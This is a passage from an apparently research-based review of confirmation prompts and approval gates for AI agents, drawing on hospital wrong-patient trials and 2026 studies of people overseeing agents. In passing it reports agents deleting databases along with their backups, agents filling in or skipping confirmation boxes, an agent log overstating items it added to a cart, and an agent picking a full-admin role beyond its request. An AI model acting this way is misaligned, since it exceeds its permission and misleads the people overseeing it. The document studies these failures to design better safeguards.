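Re-entry takes longer than a click, about 6.6 seconds in the trial, so part of its advantage could come from the pause. A study of a pause without re-entry gives some idea of how much. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) put a verification dialog in front of every ordering session in five New York emergency departments. The dialog showed the patient's full name, birth date and record number (The Hospitalist, 2015, in a summary with the same title), and clinicians could not close it for 2.5 seconds.

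Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its starting level, so clinicians still benefited from the dialog even if they had become used to it. That is encouraging for any prompt that people see many times a day.

The study compared the same departments before and after the change, without randomisation, so the effect of new staff or a quieter season could be mistaken for that of the new dialog. Green and colleagues partly dealt with this by using inpatients as a second comparison over the same period, and the fall remained. The 30% lies between the trial's figures for a click and for re-entry, so a forced pause may explain some of what re-entry achieved, though the hospitals were different and errors were much more common in the emergency departments.

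Clinicians looked at the dialog for 4.2 seconds on average, which came to 1.5 hours of physician time for each wrong-patient event prevented. That works out to about 1,300 dialogs per event. Over a single shift, the dialog took only about 2.1 minutes.

Clinicians in that study also abandoned roughly one ordering session in 200 because they had the wrong patient. That is six or seven abandoned sessions per 1,300 dialogs, the number shown for each event prevented. In some of the extra sessions, the clinician would presumably have noticed the mistake before placing any order. Others may have been errors that would have gone through without being counted. If so, the dialog is considerably more valuable than 1.5 hours per prevented event would imply.

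*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a Bronx hospital's test of an alert that asked clinicians to enter the patient's initials and year of birth at the start of each session. If the details didn't match, the clinician could try again, in case of a typing error. A second mismatch blocked the order. Wrong-patient events fell 35%, from 6.125 to 4 a week.

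This was a before-and-after comparison over eight weeks, and the numbers are small, with 32 events after the change against 49 expected at the old rate. The hospital also reports that the emergency department's share of all such events fell from 37% to 19%. For the share to halve while the department's own count fell by a third, events elsewhere in the hospital must have risen from about 10 a week to about 17. The rise, which the paper does not explain, suggests that the count can vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the alert. The main reason to believe the 35% reduction is that it agrees with the randomised trial.

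Re-entry took clinicians 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 once they were used to it. Some told the project team that the alert made them notice the wrong patient before they had typed anything, so re-entry seems to work partly by interrupting them. Salmasian and colleagues' patient photographs took no extra time, but only re-entry is supported by a randomised trial.

### Ways around the check

The Bronx alert covered about three-quarters of the screen, but the patient's name and birth date were still visible in the header of the open record. A clinician in the wrong record could copy the initials from the header, and the software would accept them because, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, it checked them against that same record. P(own answer) is then zero, since the initials came from the screen. Zane Last, who presented the project, acknowledged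 that residents sometimes invented workarounds, though the hospital kept them to a minimum (Healthcare Innovation's *St. Barnabas Health System's Breakthrough Around Wrong-Patient CPOE Medication Errors* (2019)).

An approver asked to type the target can copy it from the conversation with the agent instead of checking it. If the agent has just written "I found Alex Rivera at Northgate", a hurried approver will take "Northgate" from there. The confirmation prompt can cover the conversation while it waits for the answer, and it should never print the expected answer beside the input box.

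Barcodes don't remove the problem. Many hospitals print one on each patient's wristband for nurses to scan. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) note in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that staff can scan a copy of the wristband away from the bed. The software then records a correct scan even though nobody has identified the patient.

Re-entry can also fail when it asks for a detail that the candidates share. US hospitals used to register newborns under names such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson. Both are girls under a year old with the initials B.J., so the trial's re-entry question could not have told them apart. In another before-and-after study, Adelman's group tried names that include the mother's first name, such as Wendysgirl Jackson and Brendagirl Johnson, and the odds of a wrong-patient order in a newborn intensive care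 unit fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. For an agent's prompt, the gate can look up which field differs between the candidates and ask about that one.

Typing a fixed word is even worse. Some programs ask the user to type DELETE before they delete anything, but the word is the same for the test database and the live one, so the user types the same thing whether or not the target is right. Typing the word can stop an accidental click from deleting something, and the few seconds it takes might lead someone to think again. But after the twentieth time, people will type it as automatically as they clicked "yes".

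An agent that operates a web browser can also fill in the box itself, by reading the repository's name on the page and typing it. Many agents never see the box because they call the service directly. GitHub's command-line tool asks for the repository's name before deleting it, but adding `--yes` skips the question. In the PocketOS case, the hosting provider deleted the volume as soon as the request arrived. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval counts as a second check only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce it. Re-entry therefore belongs in the gate, where the agent can't complete it.

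People find ways around checks that stop them from working. The 2016 US guidance on patient identification told hospitals to let clinicians open only one record at a time, since interruptions often left them in the wrong one. A later randomised trial and several weaker studies found that the limit had no effect on wrong-patient errors, and clinicians reported risky ways around it, such as using a colleague's login. Weatherford and colleagues report that the revised guidance drops the limit, rates photographs and barcodes as strongly supported, and does not list re-entry as a separate practice. An early fault in the Bronx alert also stopped clinicians from working, by locking them out of a patient's orders for the patient's entire stay.

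### Delays and changing layouts

Some designs try to hold a person's attention without asking them to enter the target. Some keep the "Allow" button inactive for a moment, as the New York dialog did, and others direct people to the important line. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested dialogs that made one field stand out visually and dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky option so that people would look at that field first.

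In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues trained people to dismiss a pop-up by showing it many times, then changed the text in one field and counted how many people noticed. The more often people had seen a plain pop-up, the fewer noticed the change. Repetition had much less effect when the design made people interact with the changed field. The task was artificial, with nothing at stake, but the result suggests that making approvers interact with the target works better than making them wait.

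The other common idea is to vary how a prompt looks. Vance and colleagues found that people kept heeding warnings for longer when the appearance varied. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports, from brain-scan research, that people respond less to a warning the second time they see it, and that their attention recovers after a period without warnings. Showing a prompt less often could therefore bring some of the same benefit without changing how it looks. However, according to *APOLLO* (2024), a paper on a tool that warns people about phishing emails, no known browser or mail program varies its phishing warnings in this way.

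Moving the buttons is different from changing the colours. In *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues (2020) had 19 people choose the right name for a picture from two positions on a screen. Each name stayed in one position for 80 trials, and then the positions became random again.

| | Random positions | Fixed positions | Random again |
|---|---|---|---|
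| Laboratory, mean time | 1.16 s | 0.72 s | 1.18 s |
| Laboratory, wrong choices | 6.2% | 2.4% | 7.6% |
| Own phones, mean time | 2.49 s | 2.11 s | 2.41 s |
| Own phones, wrong choices | 3.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% |

The second pair of rows comes from a similar task that appeared on people's own phones over 78 days, with 12 people in the analysis. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

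In the laboratory, breaking the habit removed the speed it had brought and tripled the mistakes. It didn't make anyone more accurate than they had been at the start. Shuffling "Allow" and "Refuse" would probably slow an approver by less than half a second, far short of the four seconds clinicians spent on the identity dialog, and some approvers would hit the wrong button. Garaialde and colleagues still think deliberate disruption is justified where a habitual response could do irreversible harm. The experiment did not test whether disruption makes people notice a wrong target, which is what an agent's prompt has to do. Shuffling the names in a list of candidates is easier to defend, because the approver has to read the names to answer.

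All of these devices take effort. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested several kinds of obstacle between 24 people and a chatbot's answers. Every obstacle raised the workload people reported compared with ordinary ChatGPT, and many raised it above the level for writing without AI. Participants were frustrated when an obstacle seemed out of proportion to the task, so a company that requires re-entry for contracts should not require it for lunch invitations.

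### Re-entry and AI agents

The hospital studies measured people checking their own choice, and no comparable trial seems to exist for people checking an agent's. The chatbot study tested obstacles to reading, but its participants were not approving actions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) did study agents, but it looked at how often they should stop for confirmation. One participant preferred doing a task alone to checking each of the agent's steps, and retyping or reselecting the target at every step would be even more work. The most detailed prompts that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found in commercial products were summaries that expand on request, which still rely on the approver to recognise the error.

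There are reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller effect with agents. A doctor who opens the wrong record has chosen it, and may already have the wrong patient in mind when the alert appears. An approver who told an agent to "email Alex" has not seen which Alex the agent chose before the prompt appears, so if the prompt hides that choice, it cannot influence the approver's answer.

However, the doctor has usually just met the patient and knows their age and sex, while many approvers know much less about their targets. Someone who inherited the contract last week may know only that it goes to "Alex, the lawyer", and someone who asked the agent to delete old customer records may not know a single customer by name. The easiest way for them to find the answer is to ask the agent, which would repeat its own choice. The prompt therefore needs an "I don't know" button that holds the action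 until the approver has checked with someone other than the agent.

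## Experiments that compare approval screens for agents

Several experiments from 2026 measured how many of an agent's bad requests people approved. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is the most useful here because it compared four approval screens on the same set of requests.

### Four screens for the same requests

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited on social media. They reviewed requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Each person used one of the four screens and made 12 decisions after two practice rounds. Six of the 12 requests broke a restriction the user had set. This gave 960 decisions in total, with 120 on bad requests and 120 on legitimate ones for each screen.

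The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments of the call, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth screen showed the same facts as the log but organized them around the consequence of the action. One sentence just above the buttons linked the pending action to its history, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer could open the events behind the sentence and decide whether this was a breach, since the screen didn't label it as one.

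| Screen | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the plainest screen to 76% with the consequence screen, while the false refusal rate rose from 8% to 14%. Most of the gain came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging that information is uncertain. After adjusting for the task and for differences between people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen cut bad approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more,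 so the true difference may be zero. They call the whole analysis exploratory because they did not preregister it.

The benefit of showing the exact arguments, the step closest to showing the resolved target, is also uncertain. People approved 14 fewer bad requests out of 120. A rough calculation gives an interval from about 1 point worse to 24 points better, but it treats every decision as independent, which probably makes the interval too narrow. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 31-point gap between the plainest screen and the consequence screen.

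If the study's rates carried over to the office agent with 10 wrong requests in 1,000, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would stop about three more wrong actions. It would also block nearly 60 more correct ones and add almost five hours of reading. The change would be worthwhile if the three errors were deleted databases, but not if they were calendar entries.

The consequence sentences in the study were always correct. In real use, a program that tracks files and recipients has to write them. When Hossain and colleagues tested their program separately, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. If the program misses a violation, the screen may reassure the reviewer. Nobody has measured how people respond to a wrong consequence sentence.

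### Errors in the call and errors in its history

Hossain and colleagues describe a violation as local if the tool call and its arguments reveal it, as when an agent tries to send money to someone the user has ruled out. A violation is cumulative if it can be seen only by connecting the call to earlier steps, as with the `report.csv` file that would have given the auditor raw invoice rows.

Showing the exact target helps with a local violation because the approver can compare the target with the rule. If the user has said that nothing may go to Northgate, the address `alex.rivera@northgate.example` shows that the action would break that rule. Showing the target can't help in the auditor case because the recipient is correct, and a photograph or re-entry would only confirm that.

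Two-thirds of the bad requests in the study were cumulative. The results for each kind cover only the two fullest screens:

| | Full log: approved | Consequence screen: approved |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Violations that depend on a chain of steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

(The last row overlaps with the others.) People approved a quarter of the local violations even when the screen showed both the rule and the exact call. The consequence sentence made no difference for violations that passed through several files, perhaps because a single sentence can't explain a long chain.

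The study does not report this split for the exact-arguments screen, though the split would be the best available measure of the effect of showing the target. It is possible, but a guess, that the arguments helped only with local violations. In that case, all 14 prevented approvals would have come from 40 requests, and the approval rate for those requests would have fallen by 35 percentage points.

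A browser game with far more players supports the same conclusion. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands across 409,000 decisions were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players missed 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, such as one that wipes the disk, but approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. That command runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

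Across three commands of this type, players had a miss rate of 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the other attempts to steal data. Players chose to take part and were in a hurry, so their overall miss rate is a poor guide to the rate in offices. The difference between kinds of command is more informative because the same conditions applied to all of them. Players also blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command that clears old build files, 45% of the time.

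Another option is to show what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, a system that runs a command in a container, decides whether to allow it based on the observed effects, and restores the container if it refuses. Approvers that judged only the text of a command blocked both dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts. Using predicted effects reduced harm but not false blocking, while using observed effects reduced both. Because CAPER makes the decision itself, this is evidence that observed effects contain the information needed to decide, but it doesn't show that a hurried person would use that information.

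### Confidence that rises without accuracy

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps in a trace of text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the opening study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked the results. When the task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only half of the participants affected noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log that said the agent had put three items in a food order, though the cart held two. The log came from the agent's own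 account of its actions. An approval gate avoids this weakness by building its prompt from the tool call.

The next study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the steps, a text with clickable citations, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took longest, at nearly nine minutes per task against six and a half. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

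Only the last study measured confidence. It compared the ordinary trace with a new interface that linked a checklist to the trace. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. Their average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and from 3.6 to 4.8 when they accepted a wrong answer.

People missed 11 of 24 errors with either interface, as calculated from the published averages. The new design helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but it didn't help them catch more. Its two additional correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting answers that were right. With 12 people, the rise in confidence is also uncertain, and the interval for wrongly accepted answers only just excludes zero.

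Green check marks may explain part of the rise. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but copied the agent's mistakes, so the interface showed a check mark for any requirement the trace wrongly recorded as met. An approval prompt that prints "✓ recipient matches your request" based only on the agent's report could mislead users in the same way.

Hossain and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They scored confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. The score fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the consequence screen. The consequence screen gave no verdict, and its facts came from a separate monitor instead of the agent, which could plausibly explain the better result. But the tasks also differed, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants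 judged finished answers instead of approving actions.

### Wanting a prompt and using it well

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operate a computer on live websites. They compared four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than whether they corrected one once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with a comparable improvement in stopping the ones that still occurred. No strategy scored best on every rating.

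Participants' accounts suggested that they stepped in when a risky moment seemed to need their judgement. An email address on an otherwise normal prompt doesn't give that impression, which is an argument for warnings such as "You have another Alex Rivera" over just printing the address.

In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, 20 students used an agent that emailed a professor without showing them the message, and 18 of them mentioned wanting a preview. Afterwards, 15 asked for better previews in general and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Their trust in the agent averaged 3.10 out of five for the email task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other four tasks.

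Higher stakes alone did not produce this reaction. Students were content for the agent to pick the final version of a graded assignment, because it only advised them and they could check the file before submitting it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and other people will see it, but they acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways. The email task had the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so weaker emails may account for some of the lost trust. No group previewed the email before it was sent, so the study can't show whether a preview would have restored trust.

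People who ask for a prompt may still approve the action it shows. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or amount.

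One group decided on every action and approved 40.3% of the seven overreaching ones. Another group first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When an overreaching action triggered a prompt under those rules, this group approved it 66.8% of the time, though they saw fewer prompts than the first group and the wording was the same.

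Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already taken care of the risk. The comparison isn't fully fair, because Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group after the random assignment, and that group saw only the actions their own rules sent back. Some of the overreach was also mild. In the group that decided on everything, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome.

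### Why catch rates differ so much

Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped 45% to 76% of bad requests, depending on the screen. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6%, but the two studies differ in several ways.

| Study | Bad requests | What people were doing | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | Reviewing requests | 45–76% |
| Yan, every action approved | 7 of 18 | Reviewing an agent's day | 60% |
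| scalex.dev | About 1 in 3 | Looking for threats in a timed game | 66% |
| Anthropic | One per session | Coding | 13.6% |

How common the bad requests were probably matters a great deal, because someone who has already refused two requests out of five will look for a third. But the first three rows don't follow a neat order, so other differences seem to matter more once bad requests are common.

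The difference in what the screens showed can't explain the gap and, if anything, should have narrowed it. Anthropic's testers could see the full text of a plainly dangerous command. In Hossain and colleagues' study, most of the bad requests were cumulative, and the short description left out the history that would have exposed them. People still caught 45% of the bad requests with that screen, so the descriptions must have offered some clue.

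The other likely cause is whether people see themselves as reviewers. Hossain and colleagues' participants had nothing to do but review requests, and they spent 16 seconds on a typical one even with the barest screen. The testers were busy coding and had no reason to think the prompts were the test.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to do with an agent that an attacker had secretly manipulated. The researchers did not present it as a security study. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the manipulation, though three-quarters had said they felt confident of noticing AI risks. The 8.6% isn't a catch rate in the sense used here, because the attacks were hidden in the agent's work instead of on a prompt.

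People who review code carefully may also be less careful with approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported reviewing six of seven types of action less closely than other developers did. Both results are self-reported.

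None of these experiments varied one cause while holding the others fixed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from rarity and how much from distraction. Hossain and colleagues suggest that future studies vary how common the violations are. Until someone does, 76% is best treated as an upper limit for an approver at work.

A better screen might also achieve less in an office than in the study. The consequence screen multiplied the catch rate by about 1.7, which would raise the testers' 13.6% to only about 23%. This estimate is crude, and it would be too low where an ordinary prompt hides the target completely.

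### Which errors each design has faced

The table below shows the state of the evidence for each main design and each kind of error that a prompt might catch. "Measured" means someone counted how many such errors people caught or made with the design, in any field. "Inferred" means related evidence, or the way the design works, suggests which way the effect would go. "Untested" means neither applies. Seven of the 36 cells are measured, but only one of those results comes from people approving an agent's requests. It concerns the effect of showing the instruction and history on breaches that build up over several steps. The other six come from hospitals, banks and aviation.

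| Error | Exact target | Instruction and history | Preview of records | Dry run | Readback | Re-entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or account | Measured: helps | Inferred: helps | Inferred: helps | Untested | Measured: helps | Measured: helps |
| One digit or character wrong | Measured: most get through | Untested | Untested | Untested | Measured: helps a little | Inferred: helps |
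| Set of records too wide | Inferred: little help | Untested | Inferred: helps | Inferred: helps | Untested | Inferred: helps if the approver enters the expected count |
| Wrong environment | Inferred: helps if labelled | Untested | Inferred: helps if labelled | Inferred: helps | Untested | Untested |
| Right target, wrong content | Inferred: no help | Inferred: helps | Inferred: helps if it shows the content | Inferred: helps | Measured: helps | Inferred: no help |
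| Breach visible only through earlier steps | Inferred: no help | Measured: helps | Untested | Untested | Inferred: no help | Inferred: no help |

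## When to ask, and when undo, limits or automatic checks do better

Showing the exact target won't stop an approver who sees 60 prompts a day from learning to click "yes" out of habit. Each prompt about something minor, such as a lunch invitation, makes them a little less likely to read the one about a contract. Some designers therefore think software should mostly stop asking and make mistakes easy to reverse. Others leave the decision to fixed rules or to another program.

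### The case for undo

Interface designers argued for undo long before AI agents existed. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, observed that people who have seen an "Are you sure?" box a few times click "OK" out of habit, even when they should click "Cancel" (summarised in Salon, 2000). The software writer David Platt wrote in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* that he had never seen anyone click "No" and be glad of it.

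Raskin's son Aza made the fullest case for undo in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. He argued that stronger warnings fail too, because people hurry to get rid of a louder one. The game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name before deleting it, and he thought this made them concentrate on the typing instead of on whether they wanted to delete the character. Undo avoids the problem because it takes up the user's time only when something has gone wrong.

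Raskin gave no measurements to support his claim about typing, and the hospital trial, in which re-entry cut wrong-patient orders by 41%, counts against it. His claim and the trial result may be compatible, because he was worried about people who regret a deletion, while re-entry checks which patient or record they mean.

Undo also works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A person who deletes the wrong file by hand often sees it disappear, but an agent may delete it while the user is in a meeting, and the user may not look for the file until it can no longer be restored.

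### Delays and recycle bins

Gmail's "Undo" button works by delaying each email for a few seconds before sending it, and it can't recall a message after that (University of Alaska, *Undo Send in Gmail*). The delay is five seconds by default and at most 30 (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). That suits someone who clicks "Send" and then realizes they forgot an attachment, but it is too short for an agent's email, which the user may not know about yet.

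A gate could hold the contract for ten minutes and notify the user that it will go to `alex.rivera@northgate.example` unless they stop it. This is a weaker check than a prompt that needs an answer, because silence counts as consent, as it does in radio hearback. It also delays urgent messages, as one of Raskin's readers objected.

For records, the equivalent is soft deletion, which hides a record and keeps it for a fixed period. HubSpot, a widely used customer database, gives programs two calls for deleting contacts. One archives a contact, which users can restore for 90 days (HubSpot's *Archive a contact*), and the other erases it permanently (HubSpot's *Permanently delete a contact (GDPR-compliant)*). An agent that has only the first call cannot permanently delete the five active customers. The company still needs the second call for customers who have a legal right to erasure, but a person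 can run it.

HubSpot's *Understand restorable and permanent contact deletions* lists what restoring a deleted contact doesn't bring back, including the contact's place on mailing lists and in automated workflows. If the five customers were restored after a week, they might stop receiving renewal reminders without anyone noticing.

The agent must not be able to switch off undo. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, Google's file storage keeps deleted files for seven days by default, and nobody can permanently delete them during that time. An administrator can set the period to zero for later deletions, so an agent with an administrator's rights could do that before deleting the files. In both the PocketOS and the DataTalks.Club cases, the command that destroyed the database also destroyed its backups.

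### Actions that nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five levels and suggest a policy for each.

| Level | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Searching the contacts | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | Making a booking that the user can cancel for a small fee | Ask, or spend from a budget the user has approved |
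| Hard to recover | Changing who can log in to a server | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing the contract to another company | Never act without a person's approval |

An action can be undone only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The contract email fails the last condition because the rival would still know what it said after the message was deleted.

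Sorting real tools this way takes judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI model, agreed with the draft label for only 75 of them, and usually preferred a stricter label for the rest.

Undo can also destroy somebody else's work. In one test, an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the person's change every time. Software that merged the versions kept that change, but a person had to decide what to do when both edits touched the same line.

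Designers have to prepare an undo before the action runs, because a deletion removes the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore splits each tool into a step that saves what the reversal will need, the action itself, and a script that reverses it. It allows no reversal for a few operations, such as sending external email and making a payment. A user can send the former colleague a message asking them to ignore the contract, but this compensates for the first email without reversing it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends that an undo screen mark the effects it can't reverse, so that users don't rely on it to undo everything.

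Agents are unreliable at undoing actions. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, put agents that operate a computer into a wrong state and measured how often they returned to the earlier one. The strongest open model they tested did so less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling agents to go back raised their success by about 18 percentage points on average, but none recovered reliably. Newer models probably do better, but restoring a saved copy doesn't depend on the agent's ability to recover.

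### A rule for when asking pays

A prompt is worth showing if it prevents more loss than it costs:

p × c × L > I + (1 − p) × f × D

Here p is the probability that the target is wrong, c the catch rate and L the loss if the wrong action goes ahead. On the other side, I is the loss from interrupting the approver, f the false refusal rate and D the loss from stopping an action that was right. Lecture notes by Mutlu, a professor of interaction design, trace this idea to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that software should weigh the expected benefits of acting against the expected losses.

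The numbers in this example are invented. The approver's time costs €36 an hour, or one cent a second. Reading an email prompt takes ten seconds, and reading a preview of 200 customers takes two minutes. Approvers refuse 2% of correct emails and 10% of correct deletions. Each of these refusals costs €5 for an email and €20 for a deletion.

| | Contract email | Lunch invitation | Permanent deletion | Restorable deletion |
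|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong target (p) | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate (c) | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Loss (L) | €2,000 | €2 | €20,000 | €100 |
| Loss that the prompt prevents | €8.00 | €0.01 | €600 | €3.00 |
| Cost of the prompt | €0.20 | €0.20 | €3.10 | €3.10 |

The gate should ask for confirmation of the contract and the permanent deletion, but let the lunch invitation go out without asking. For emails, a prompt that shows the recipient breaks even when a wrong email would lose about €50. A yes/no prompt that doesn't show the recipient would break even at about €1,000, because it is no more likely to stop a wrong email than a right one.

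For the restorable deletion, asking and not asking come out about equal only if somebody always notices the mistake in time, which keeps the loss at €100. If there is a 10% chance that nobody notices and the company loses the full €20,000, the expected loss rises to €2,090. The prompt then prevents about €63 of that loss, so the gate should show it. Soft deletion can replace a prompt only where people reliably discover mistakes before the restore period ends.

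The formula treats each prompt separately, so it ignores how one prompt affects later ones. Suppose an approver checks 100 emails a day, one of which carries a contract, and the 99 trivial prompts lower the catch rate for the contract from 40% to 10%. That drop costs €6 a day, or about six cents per trivial prompt, on top of the 20 cents each already costs. If the same approver also checks database deletions, the extra cost is far higher.

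Several agents may also need answers from the same person. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled agents that could search for missing information or ask a person who answers one question at a time. They proved that no policy that scores each task separately is always optimal, because a question from one agent delays the others. Their policy, which estimates how much pairs of tasks delay each other, had an average cost 18 to 31% lower than three standard rules in simulations. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it does not account for habituation.

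The chance that the action is wrong, p, is the hardest number to supply. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimated how likely each possible meaning of a request was and asked only when the expected benefit of an answer outweighed the burden of the question. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, in tasks such as choosing flights and shopping. But a model that has seen only one Alex Rivera will put p near zero, even if there is another. A gate could instead use measured error rates for each kind of action, and raise p when its own search finds a second match.

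### How often to check during a long task

The formula determines whether to ask about one action. *When Should Users Check?* covers where to put checks in a multi-step task when an early mistake spoils every later step.

The researchers first watched eight people use three commercial agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Participants mostly checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the error. Then they told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of steps and what it had done. In one case the agent listed "click July 4th" but had selected 9 July.

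The model turns this sequence into expected time. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check is at step j, the expected time is the sum of:

- the time to confirm the result at step j
- the chance that all the steps are right, times the expected time for the rest of the task
- for each step m where the first error could be, the chance that it is there, times the time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m, correct the error, redo steps m to j and finish the task.

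A program works backwards from the last step and finds the next check that makes this sum smallest. In the paper's five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the other three succeed 85 to 90% of the time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the best plan is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5.

The researchers then tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. The extra checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the extra checks.

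These savings depend on how often the agent fails. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and at the accuracy used in the model for shopping, an agent would complete all eight steps correctly only about a third of the time. More reliable agents need fewer checks. The model also counts only time, as if the agent could fix any mistake by redoing the step. Redoing the contract email would send the draft to the lawyer, but the rival would still have a copy. The researchers suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

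### Limits, lists and classifiers

A gate can also refuse an action without asking anyone. A limit of 250 records per deletion would stop the agent that typed 9 days instead of 90 and selected 1,900 customers. It wouldn't stop the deletion of 200 customers, five of them active. The limit also has to cover a whole day or task, or the agent could delete the 1,900 in eight batches. Citigroup's hard blocks had this gap because they cancelled only orders that were individually too large.

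A list of allowed recipients can be more precise, depending on what it covers. If it contains all the user's contacts, an email to either Rivera passes. If it is specific to the contract and contains only `harlanlegal.example`, the gate blocks the email to Northgate. But people have to write these lists, and they tend to write loose ones. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let almost any shell command run without a prompt.

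A classifier needs no list because it judges each call in the context of the conversation. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It can also compare the target with the request. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing and the agent chose a role with full administrative control, the classifier stopped it. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions and users chose their own mode, so the classifier may not account for all of the difference.

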